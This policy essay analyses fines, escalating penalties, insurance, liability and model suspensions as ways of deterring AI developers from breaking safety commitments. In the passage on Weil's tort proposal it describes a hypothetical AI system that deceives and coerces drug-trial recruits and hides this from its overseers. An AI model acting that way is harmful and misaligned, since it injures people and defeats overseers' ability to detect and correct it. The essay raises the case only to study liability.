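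When the wording of a commitment remains unclear, a developer could ask the regulator for a binding interpretation before release. If OpenAI had been able to ask whether high cybersecurity risk alone required misalignment safeguards, it might have had an answer in a few weeks. The regulator could publish its answer with trade secrets removed, so that other developers with similar wording would know how to interpret theirs. A developer that chose not to ask would struggle to defend itself later by calling its own rule ambiguous.

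## Higher penalties for repeat violations

In Becker's model, the right fine for a repeat breach is the same as for the first. The example developer gains $100 million by skipping a test and has a 25% chance of being sanctioned, so a fine above $400 million deters it on every release. If it skips the test anyway, the fine was too low, and the obvious remedy is to raise it for everyone.

Legislators often reserve higher penalties for companies with previous violations. New York will allow penalties three times as high for a later violation as for a first one. Economists have found reasons for such escalation, but they have also found cases in which later penalties should be lower.

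### What a record tells the state

Some first violations are mistakes by the developer or the court. Suppose, as before, that an honest developer has a 5% chance of being fined wrongly over a release, while one that skips its tests has a 25% chance of being fined. If nine developers in ten are honest, a developer fined over one release has a 64% chance of being honest. If the state fines it over the next release too, that probability falls to 26%. A modest first fine therefore spares many honest developers a heavy penalty, and a heavy second fine falls mostly on developers that skip their tests. This works only if the errors are independent. If a court misreads the same ambiguous sentence twice, the second fine adds no evidence that the developer skipped its tests.

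A record can also show that a company gains more from breaking the rule than the state assumed. If the example developer skips a test despite a fine of $410 million, its managers may value a month's lead at $200 million, and the fine would then have to exceed $800 million. But this argument depends on what offenders gain. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) considers people who could offend up to twice and distinguishes four cases by how much they might gain. In one case it may be best to punish the second offense more severely, in another less severely, and in the other two the record makes no difference.

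### The threat of a higher fine later

*On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives a reason to raise penalties for repeat violations even if regulators learn nothing about a company from its record. A company considering its first breach knows that getting caught would mean a fine for that breach and higher fines for any later ones, which makes the first breach more expensive.

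Suppose a developer has a 25% chance of being fined each time it skips a test, and its first fine would be $300 million and its second $500 million. Skipping a test would gain it $80 million this year and $150 million next year. This year's expected fine is $75 million, which is too low on its own to deter the developer. But a fine this year would raise next year's expected fine from $75 million to $125 million, reducing the expected profit from skipping next year's test from $75 million to $25 million. A 25% chance of losing that $50 million adds $12.5 million to the expected cost of skipping this year's test. The total is $87.5 million, which exceeds the $80 million gain, so the developer runs the test.

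Higher penalties for repeat violations add deterrence only if the developer expects that it may want to break the rule again. A company that plans a single breach to win one decisive race has little reason to care about a larger fine for a second. This is a serious weakness in frontier AI, where some founders seem to believe in such a race.

### When later penalties should fall

The economist Winand Emons argued in 2003 that fines should sometimes fall with each offense. In his model, people can offend twice, and the state wants to deter both offenses while spending as little as possible on catching offenders. People also have limited wealth, so a larger fine for the first offense leaves less for the state to take for the second. The state does best to fine the first offense more heavily, because someone who never commits a first offense can't commit a second.

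This result depends on the limit on wealth, which hardly applies to a developer with $40 billion in revenue and a fine of $1 million or even $400 million. The result fits a small lab better, since the lab could lose everything it has to one large fine.

A change in the chance of detection can also justify a lower or higher fine. If investigators watch a company more closely after its first violation, a smaller fine is enough to deter the next one. Managers who had assumed nobody would catch them may also take the risk more seriously. But *Repeat Offenders: If They Learn, We Punish Them More Severely* (Mungan, 2010) argues for higher penalties when offenders learn to evade detection. A developer that lost its first case because of an incriminating message may stop writing such messages. If that cuts the chance of a sanction from 25% to 20%, the fine has to rise to $500 million.

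### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation for why most American plants seemed to comply with pollution law even though regulators rarely fined them and the fines were small. In his model, the regulator divides companies into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and punishes violations lightly. Any company it catches moves to the second group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. A company in the second group can return to the first by passing an inspection.

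Higher penalties for repeat violations can raise compliance without raising the average fine, as a small example shows. Twelve developers each release one model per round, and each can gain $100 million by skipping a test. The state has enough staff to examine four releases a round, and an examination always reveals a skipped test.

Under a single system, the state picks four of the twelve developers at random and charges each $200 million if it skipped the test. A developer that skips the test has a one-in-three chance of paying, so it expects to lose about $67 million, and all twelve skip it.

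Now suppose the state splits them into two groups. It examines a quarter of the releases in the first group and half of those in the second. The fine is $200 million in the first group and $300 million in the second. Developers in the first group expect to pay $50 million and still skip the test, but those in the second expect to pay $150 million and run it. The groups settle at eight and four:

| | Single system | First group | Second group |
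|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Examinations per round | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine for a skipped test | $200 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Developers that run the test | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fines imposed per round | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each round, the state catches two developers in the first group and clears two in the second, so the two pairs switch groups. The state examines as many developers as before, and the average fine is unchanged because nobody pays the $300 million, but a third of the developers now comply.

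The higher fine is unnecessary in this example. A developer in the second group wants to return to the first, where it can make money by skipping tests, and it can return only by passing an examination. If it gives future releases the same weight as the current one, any fine above about $133 million makes it comply. Without the prospect of returning, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

In the example, eight of the twelve developers still skip the test in every round. Harrington's approach gets the most compliance it can when a regulator can't inspect often enough or impose large enough fines to deter everyone. With the same four examinations, a flat fine above $300 million would have secured full compliance.

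Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar design, the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator begins with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company doesn't cooperate, and can shut it down in the worst cases. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down. Harrington assumes companies only calculate what is in their interest, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite think many managers want to obey the law and may become resentful if the regulator punishes them first. They also argue that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can impose severe sanctions.

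In California, an official can write to a developer about a missing test, but the next step under SB 53 is a lawsuit, and the maximum fine is no higher for repeat violations. A company that ignores the letter therefore knows that the consequences under that law can't get much worse.

### Escalation in air-pollution law

The best evidence on escalation comes from the EPA, which labels the worst and most persistent air polluters "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and they keep the label until they resolve every outstanding violation. In 2011, for example, a Texas oil refinery received the label after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. In 2012 the refinery had another minor release like its earlier ones, and regulators doubled the fine. They removed the label in 2013, after the refinery made two investments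 in pollution control and monitoring.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that if the EPA stopped raising penalties for repeat violations but collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, it would have to collect more than six times as much in fines.

Blundell and colleagues studied 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Plants were in compliance in 95.6% of the quarterly observations, and only 4.2% of plants ever became high priority violators. High priority violators invested in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for ordinary violators. That fits Harrington's model, though high priority violators probably also had more to fix.

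Because escalation was part of EPA enforcement across the country, the researchers couldn't compare plants with and without it. They built a model in which each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and high-priority status it would otherwise face. Enforcement escalates more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, and the researchers used plants' responses to these differences to estimate how much each burden costs a plant. They then simulated the plants' decisions under other rules.

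The 164% is therefore a prediction from a model in which plants understand the enforcement system and minimize their costs. In a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues used an earlier version of the model and put the increase in damage at 267%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The draft also found that raising fines even more steeply for high priority violators would have little effect on pollution, so most of the benefit seems to come from raising fines for these violators at all. The label itself was as bad for the average plant as an extra fine of $10,900 every quarter, possibly because it damaged relations with the neighbors.

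Many violations at industrial plants start as faults that the plant can repair by buying equipment, and a first fault seldom kills anyone. Escalating fines suit these violations because they give the plant time to fix the problem before the fines become severe. That reason doesn't apply to an AI developer that decides to skip a test, because the developer doesn't need time to learn how to run it.

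Higher penalties for repeat violations are also common in other fields. Under guidelines from 2006, the European Commission can raise a cartel fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement of the same or a similar kind. In American workplace-safety law, the maximum fine for a repeated violation is ten times the maximum for an ordinary serious one. It is hard to tell from either rule whether higher fines deter violations, because the companies that pay them are the ones that offend most. Counts of repeat offenders can also mislead, because a company named in three cartel decisions may have joined all three cartels before it was first caught, and so never had a chance to respond to a fine.

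### New York's threefold step

A fine that triples for repeat violations can still be too small to deter them. At a 25% probability of sanction, New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a later violation would cost the example developer $750,000 on average, against a gain of $100 million. Offsetting that gain would take a fine of $400 million, and even if the maximum tripled with every violation, it wouldn't exceed that amount until the seventh.

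The increase for repeat violations would matter more under the daily fines in the proposed RAISE Act 2.0. A repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS. That is still too low to deter a month-long breach, but a repeat violator that never repaired its breach would owe $400 million in fines after about four and a half months, compared with 13 months for a first violation.

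### What counts as a repeat

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the penalty clause in force from January, refers to "a first violation" and a "subsequent violation" without defining either term. It also sets no limit on how long an earlier violation counts. Courts will have to interpret the terms unless the legislature or the new state office defines them first.

The most immediate uncertainty is whether violations in the same case can count as subsequent to one another. Suppose a developer skips a test, publishes a false report about it and fails to send the state a required document. If all three count as first violations, the maximum is $3 million. If the second and third count as subsequent, it is $7 million. Daily fines could make the difference much larger. If a court treated every day after the first as a subsequent violation, 30 days would cost up to $88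 million, and a first offender would pay almost as much as a repeat offender. The higher penalty, which is meant for companies that ignore a warning, would then apply to companies that had never received one. It would be better to count everything the state charges over one release as one violation when deciding whether the higher maximum applies, and let the daily rate account for duration.

The legislature also has to decide whether any earlier breach raises the fine or only a similar one. If any breach counts, a developer that once filed a quarterly summary late faces triple the fine in a later dispute over its weapons tests. If only the same kind counts, a developer could commit each of the law's four kinds of breach once at the lower rate. The cartel guidelines' "same or similar" wording is a reasonable compromise. Under that wording, lying about a test and skipping it could count as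 similar, because both defeat the purpose of the framework, while a late filing would raise the fine only for further late filings.

A look-back period sets how long an old violation counts against a company. American workplace-safety officials generally look back five years. In AI, five years spans several generations of models and perhaps a complete change of management, which is an argument for a shorter period. However, with only a dozen developers and few cases, a two-year period might expire before the state brought a second case against the same developer.

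The date when the repeat-violation period starts matters as much as its length. Suppose a developer skips a test in 2027, the state sues in 2028 and the last appeal ends in 2031. If a violation counts as a repeat only when it follows a final judgment, any violation the developer commits before the appeal ends is fined at the lower rate. The developer would also have a strong reason to prolong the appeal. If an accusation were enough, the state could raise a fine based on a claim that later failed. Legislators could avoid both problems by starting the period when the state gives written notice of the first violation, and applying the higher fine only if a court later confirms that violation. The developer would know from the notice that it risked a higher fine for another violation. The law should also specify whether a settlement counts as a prior violation, since a company that settles without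 admitting anything will otherwise argue that it has none.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may leave a loophole for corporate groups. It defines affiliates as companies under common control and counts their revenue toward the $500 million threshold, but its penalty clause refers only to "a large frontier developer". A group that trains its next model in a new subsidiary could argue that the subsidiary has no record of violations. The simplest fix is to attach the record to the whole group and to any company that takes over the models or the staff who built them. A buyer that had nothing to do with the breach would then inherit the record, which might seem harsh, but it can check for violations before it agrees on a price.

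States must also decide whether to count judgments from other states as earlier violations. California, New York and Illinois have such similar laws that one release could violate all three. If New York counted a Californian judgment as a first violation, it could triple the fine for the same skipped test, although the developer had broken its promise only once. If each state ignored the others' judgments, a developer could lose a case in all three and still be a first offender in each. New York could instead count another state's judgment only if it concerned a different release. The European cartel guidelines similarly let the Commission take earlier findings by national authorities into account.

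### Few developers and slow cases

Higher penalties for repeat violations have no direct effect until a developer is sanctioned a second time, which may take a very long time in frontier AI. A developer that broke its safety framework once a year, with a 25% chance of a sanction each time, would receive its second sanction after eight years on average, even if every case were resolved immediately. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine due in eight years is equivalent to less than half that amount today, and the managers who now decide whether to comply may have left by then.

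With so few developers, the state also won't see enough cases to learn much from any one company's record. But officials can know each developer well enough to notice, without a formula, that the same team has twice reported its tests late.

The most serious objection is that the first violation may do irreversible harm. Under Harrington's scheme, the state tolerates first violations in exchange for fewer repeats. That is acceptable for a late report or an honest dispute about an ambiguous threshold, but a single release without biological-weapons filters could help someone kill thousands of people, and a higher fine for the next violation would not undo that. Emons's conclusion makes more sense here than in general, because the state has to concentrate deterrence on the first offense if there may be no second.

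A penalty schedule can set the starting fine according to how dangerous the breach is. A developer that knowingly released a model without its promised weapons filters would face the maximum fine for its first violation. Fines for late documents would start low and rise with each repeat. This also preserves marginal deterrence, meaning that a developer already committing a minor breach still has a reason to avoid a more serious one.

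### More scrutiny or higher fines

After a first violation, the state can raise the fine for the next one or have examiners watch the developer more closely. Closer scrutiny starts at once, whereas the higher fine takes effect only if the developer is caught again. Scrutiny also makes it harder for the developer to use what it learned from its first case to hide another violation.

Scrutiny can itself be costly. If an examination delayed each release by a week, the example developer would lose about $23 million per release, nearly eight times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation. Where maximum fines are low, a developer might fear the delay far more than the fine. A company that the state sanctioned by mistake would also bear this cost. If the state instead raised the fine by $400 million, an honest developer with a 5% chance of another wrongful fine would lose about $20 million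 per release on average, which is no more than it would lose from a week's delay. The state should therefore have examiners work alongside the developer during training and testing, when they are less likely to delay a launch.

RAISE Act 2.0 would provide some of the necessary staff. It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate the safety practices and risk assessments of every developer it covers, according to StateScoop. The state could escalate by sending examiners to a violator more often and with fuller access. More visits may achieve little without that access. Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information.

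Developers under closer scrutiny also need a clear way to return to ordinary oversight, like the one in the EPA's system. A developer could return once it had repaired the breach and passed full examinations of its next two releases. Without that prospect, it would lose the incentive that made Harrington's second group comply even under a lower fine.

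## Harms no company could pay for, and sanctions other than fines

An AI model could cause a disaster that costs more than its developer owns. However large the fine or damages award, the company would go bankrupt before it had paid for all the harm. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how being unable to pay changes a company's behavior before any accident happens. The analysis supports imposing sanctions before an accident, or using nonmonetary ones.

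### Inability to pay

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but victims could collect at most $100 billion, so the company's expected liability is $100 million. The company therefore takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $100 billion.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the company's precautions and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The harm is ℓ and the company owns y. The best level of care for society minimizes

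x + p(x)ℓ

but a company that cares only about its average result minimizes

x + p(x)y

Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and would halve the risk, to 0.05%. That reduction is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company, so the company won't buy the safeguard. The company would also release a model if doing so earned it $400 million, even though the expected harm is two and a half times that amount.

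A few technology companies have market values above $1 trillion. But much of that value is expected future profits, which might disappear in the same disaster the company would have to pay for.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so installing the safeguard a court would expect frees it from liability. The safeguard is then worth $100 million to the company, compared with $50 million under strict liability. The company would buy an $80 million safeguard only under the negligence rule, and wouldn't buy the $300 million one under either rule. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care when precautions cost money, but the safeguards here cost so little relative to the company's assets that the figures don't change.

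Penalizing the unsafe act avoids most of the problem. Leaving out the safeguard adds $500 million to the expected harm, so at a 25% probability of sanction the harm-based fine is $2 billion, or 2% of what the company owns. But this advantage depends on detection. If the state punished only one such breach in 250, the fine would have to be $125 billion, which the company couldn't pay either.

Shavell also notes that a company obeying safety rules doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still engage in too much dangerous activity.

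### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make the company pay for the full expected harm in advance. At a fair price, a policy covering the $1 trillion would cost $1 billion. The safeguard would cut the premium by $500 million, so the company would have reason to spend $300 million on it.

The law would have to require this insurance. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses the company would never bear itself, and Shavell shows that a company that cares only about its average outcome won't buy it voluntarily.

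The insurer also has to be able to check how careful the company is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear utility whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its operators. An AI insurer could verify that a developer had installed filters or run a test, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff took a worrying result seriously.

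A law could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. That would exclude small labs that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also sees this drawback in compulsory insurance.

No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so a real policy would have a limit far below that. The American nuclear industry has such a limit under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the Act caps liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can get, and points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

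### Damages after a near miss

Because even a large developer could never pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of one when their systems cause smaller harms. He imagines an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes $100,000 of damage to each of 100 participants. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, for a total of about $2 billion, which a large developer could pay.

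Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or persuaded investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. Since the developer would be liable whether or not it had broken its own rules, it couldn't escape liability by writing a vaguer safety framework.

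Current American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil replies that state courts can change these rules and that legislatures could do so sooner. He argues that his proposal fits the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that ordinary damages don't deter enough.

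Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If the jury in Weil's example chose one in 10,000 instead of one in 500, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $100 million. Weil answers that every safety policy rests on some estimate of risk, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, because a jury needs a more precise estimate to set damages than a regulator needs to decide whether a test is worth the delay.

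Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worry that strict liability might hinder innovation and see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil thinks that liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments should reward useful research with subsidies. Under Ball's plan, which is nearly the opposite of Weil's, developers that accept certification by private bodies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This might bring more developers under supervision, but deterrence of misuse would then depend heavily on the certifiers.

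The most serious problem is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. If only one dangerous deployment in ten produced a smaller accident first, the developer in Weil's example would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. If the rate were one in 100, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay.

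Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For instance, they might train a model not to deceive trial participants, but the model would still deceive people in situations nobody tested. In an online discussion, Weil accepts that this could happen. He would limit punitive damages to cases where the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

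Weil also admits that lawsuits may not reach foreign developers and that some harms are too indirect for any court to address. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous system in response, no court would hold Meta liable. Weil's proposal therefore looks more useful as a supplement to fines for unsafe acts than as a replacement. The state can impose those fines before anyone is harmed.

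### Profits, monitors and contracts

Disgorgement takes away the profit a developer made from a breach. A judge has to find that the developer broke the law and decide how much of its profit came from the breach, which is hard when a month's lead affects sales of many products. Disgorgement alone wouldn't deter the example developer, which would usually keep its profit, but it would reduce the fine needed from $400 million to $300 million. Disgorgement takes little from a developer that used an untested model only in-house, because there may be no sales to trace.

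A court or regulator can also put an outside monitor into a company that has broken the rules. The company loses some secrecy and control, and perhaps time. This sanction requires proof of an earlier breach, but lawmakers can also require outside supervision of all developers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill's text, published by her office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the government demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. A verifier would have seven days to report that it no longer stands by an earlier finding of adequate safety.

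Monitoring fails if the monitor is careless or too friendly with the developer. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A verifier that missed an obvious danger would have little to fear beyond losing its license and its reputation.

Governments can punish a developer by refusing to buy from it. If public contracts brought in 2% of the example developer's revenue, losing them would reduce its sales by $800 million a year. An agency that chooses another supplier may not have to prove a breach in court, which makes the threat quick to carry out and easy to abuse. The threat has little effect on a developer with few public contracts, and a government that depends on a company's model may be unwilling to stop using it.

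### Personal liability of executives

Individuals are even less likely than companies to be able to pay a large fine. Few executives could pay $400 million, which is why Polinsky and Shavell see a use for the threat of prison. Even a billionaire can lose her freedom or her career. But Shavell notes that prison is expensive for society.

A prosecutor usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an executive knew about a breach or intended it. This is difficult when several teams each assumed that another had run a required test. A law could make it easier by requiring the chief executive to certify, before each release, that the company has run every test its framework requires. She would then have good reason to ask each team for proof, which would also catch some accidental breaches.

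The United States has had a similar requirement for company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Executives who willfully certify false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years, but a signature alone doesn't prove that an executive knew the accounts were false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the rule, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

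One case can't show how many false accounts the law prevented, but it suggests that AI laws shouldn't rely on prison alone. A court could also take back an executive's bonus or ban her from running an AI company, and these penalties might require less proof than a prison sentence. A ban could be especially effective against a founder who cares more about building the most powerful AI than about money.

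Personal liability can also drive away cautious people. An executive facing an ambiguous rule, such as the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, might refuse to certify anything, and the company might replace her with someone less careful. Lawmakers could limit this risk by punishing only false statements of fact, such as a claim that a test took place when it didn't, and not judgments about what the results meant.

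### The cost of a suspension

A suspension can cost a developer far more than most fines. The example developer would lose about $55 million a day if it had to withdraw a model that brings in half of its revenue, so an eight-day suspension would deter it as much as a $400 million fine would. The suspension would have to be longer if the company saved a lot on computing while the model was offline, but the company might also lose revenue after the suspension if customers moved to a rival and never returned.

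Grounding an aircraft can cost its manufacturer far more than a fine. American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and kept it grounded for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the cost of producing planes it couldn't deliver. The criminal fine it agreed to a year later was about $244 million. But regulators can be slow to use this power. The 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash, and American officials grounded it only after many other countries had done so.

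### Three suspension powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the EU the power to restrict AI models. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power in the United States, as would a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, relying on an October 2026 Politico report.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
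|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the danger | No fixed threshold | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Must the danger be imminent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the danger | Any systemic risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, certain crimes by a model without human oversight, or loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |

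According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for protective measures if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments, and a provider that refuses a request risks a fine.

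Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of danger. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid the order by releasing the model under another name.

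Anthropic's draft has the same numerical threshold but requires the department to persuade a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Business Today reports that evaluators would have to notify the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act.

Neither American suspension power fits a broken safety commitment well. If a developer skipped its biological-weapons tests, the government would have to show that the model poses an imminent danger without the tests that would have been the best evidence. The EU is better placed, because the Commission can test the model itself and can act before a disaster is imminent.

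*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, similarly criticizes the bill because the government could act only on large events, even though developers would have to report several kinds of incident even if nobody was hurt. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems early.

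One such power would be to order a developer not to release a new model until it has run the missing test. The state would have to prove only that the developer had not run the test, and the developer could end the order by running it.

### Harm to users and political misuse

A suspension also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A hospital that uses the model to summarize patients' records could lose it overnight. The FRONTIER Act allows narrower orders, which might block certain uses or require a safeguard. A regulator could also make the developer return to its previous, tested model, so users would lose only the improvements.

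Suspending only the new model protects users but weakens the deterrent. If the old model still brought in most of the revenue, the developer in the example would lose only the $3.3 million a day it gained by releasing early. The suspension would have to last more than 120 days to deter it as well as a $400 million fine. It seems better to use narrow suspensions to protect the public and fines to deter developers. No suspension helps much if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

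A government could also suspend a model to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which shows how much power the executive branch has. A suspension of that length could cost the example developer about $1.1 billion, close to the EU's maximum fine.

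The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against misuse. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of every order within three days and couldn't repeat a provisional order on the same facts. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official might still restrict it by giving a different reason. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

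The bigger weakness is that courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. The example developer could lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, a court might never decide whether the order was justified.

Anthropic's requirement of a judge's approval would prevent this, but a model that was helping someone build a weapon would stay available while the court considered the case. A compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge to approve any longer suspension. A wrongful order could still cost the example developer about $385 million in lost sales, so the Secretary should have to explain in writing why the danger couldn't wait for a judge.

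## Public attitudes to penalties and what they mean for penalty schedules

Voters elect the legislators who write penalty schedules, and in some states they elect the attorneys general who enforce them. In experiments, people largely agree about which conduct is worse but agree much less about how many dollars a wrongdoer should pay. They rarely ask for a higher penalty because an offense is hard to detect. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they want AI regulation, but hardly ever what should happen to a developer that breaks the rules.

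### Shared outrage, scattered amounts

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein studied how people set punitive damages, the money a company pays as punishment on top of compensation. They gave 899 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, short descriptions of cases in which a company had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6. A second group used a similar scale to rate how severely the company should be punished, and a third chose an amount in dollars.

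The researchers then combined the individual answers into simulated juries of twelve and compared their judgments of the same cases. For the ratings of punishment, the correlation between juries was about 0.9, so two juries would usually put the cases in nearly the same order. Men and women, and people of different incomes and ethnic groups, also gave similar ratings. For dollar amounts, the correlation between juries was only about 0.4.

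Kahneman and his colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the dollar scale. Unlike a scale from 0 to 6, it has no upper limit, and the cases didn't indicate what a severe award would be. One juror might consider $100,000 a harsh punishment, while another who was equally angry at the company might think of $10 million.

In the experiment, the victim had already received the same $200,000 in compensation in every case. In real trials, compensation varies, and juries can use it as a guide. Theodore Eisenberg and his colleagues studied American trials in *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (1997) and found that punitive awards were closely related to the compensation in the same case. This challenges the idea that juries pick numbers almost at random. But it also suggests that people can set amounts more consistently when they have a relevant number to start from, and a skipped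 safety test that hurts nobody has no compensation award to serve as that number.

An irrelevant number can also influence the penalties people choose. Hastie, Schkade and Payne found in 1999 that mock jurors awarded far more in punitive damages when the victim's lawyer asked for more, even though the facts of the case were the same.

Group discussion seems to raise penalties. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had about 3,000 people judge cases alone and then in some 500 six-person juries. The juries' dollar awards were usually higher than the award their median member had favored beforehand. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted. Legislators debating a fine after an accident might talk one another into a higher one in the same way, though lobbyists also press them for lower fines.

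### Do people punish in order to deter?

In Becker's model, a breach that the state rarely catches needs a higher fine. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman, 2000) tested whether ordinary people share this view. Participants read about the same kind of wrongdoing with different chances of detection, and they chose about the same punitive damages whatever the chance.

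The participants might have overlooked the chance of detection, so in a second experiment the researchers asked people directly about policies that followed the economists' rule. Large majorities didn't want courts to reduce a penalty because the offense was easy to detect, or officials to raise one because it was hard to detect.

Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov had found something similar in *Intuitions About Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law* (1993). They asked people to penalize a company whose vaccine or birth-control pill had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce a safer product. In another, it would make the company stop production, leaving only more dangerous products on the market. Most participants chose the same penalty in both versions, as did most of a group of judges. Many people also wanted to penalize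 a company even when the penalty would be secret and the company was about to close, so the penalty could not affect anyone's future behavior.

These answers make more sense if people punish according to desert, the idea that a penalty should match the seriousness of the wrong. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson compared desert and deterrence in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002). In the first of three studies, 336 participants chose sentences for offenses that differed in moral seriousness and in features that matter for deterrence, such as how often offenders get caught. The sentences varied a good deal with seriousness and hardly at all with the chance of detection. In the third study, 351 people said they strongly supported deterrence as a goal, but then chose sentences that seemed to depend only on desert.

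That last result gives pollsters reason for caution, because a voter who says fines should deter AI companies may still object to a fine large enough to deter them.

Later research also suggests that desert matters to people when they punish, but that it isn't their only motive. Livia Keller and her colleagues (2010) repeated a related experiment, in which people choose what information to see before setting a punishment, and again found that they mostly looked for facts about what the offender deserved. In a game with real money run by Molly Crockett and her colleagues (2014), participants paid to punish people who had treated them unfairly even when the offenders would never find out, so the punishment couldn't deter anyone. But they paid more when the offenders would find out, so they seem to have cared about teaching a lesson too.

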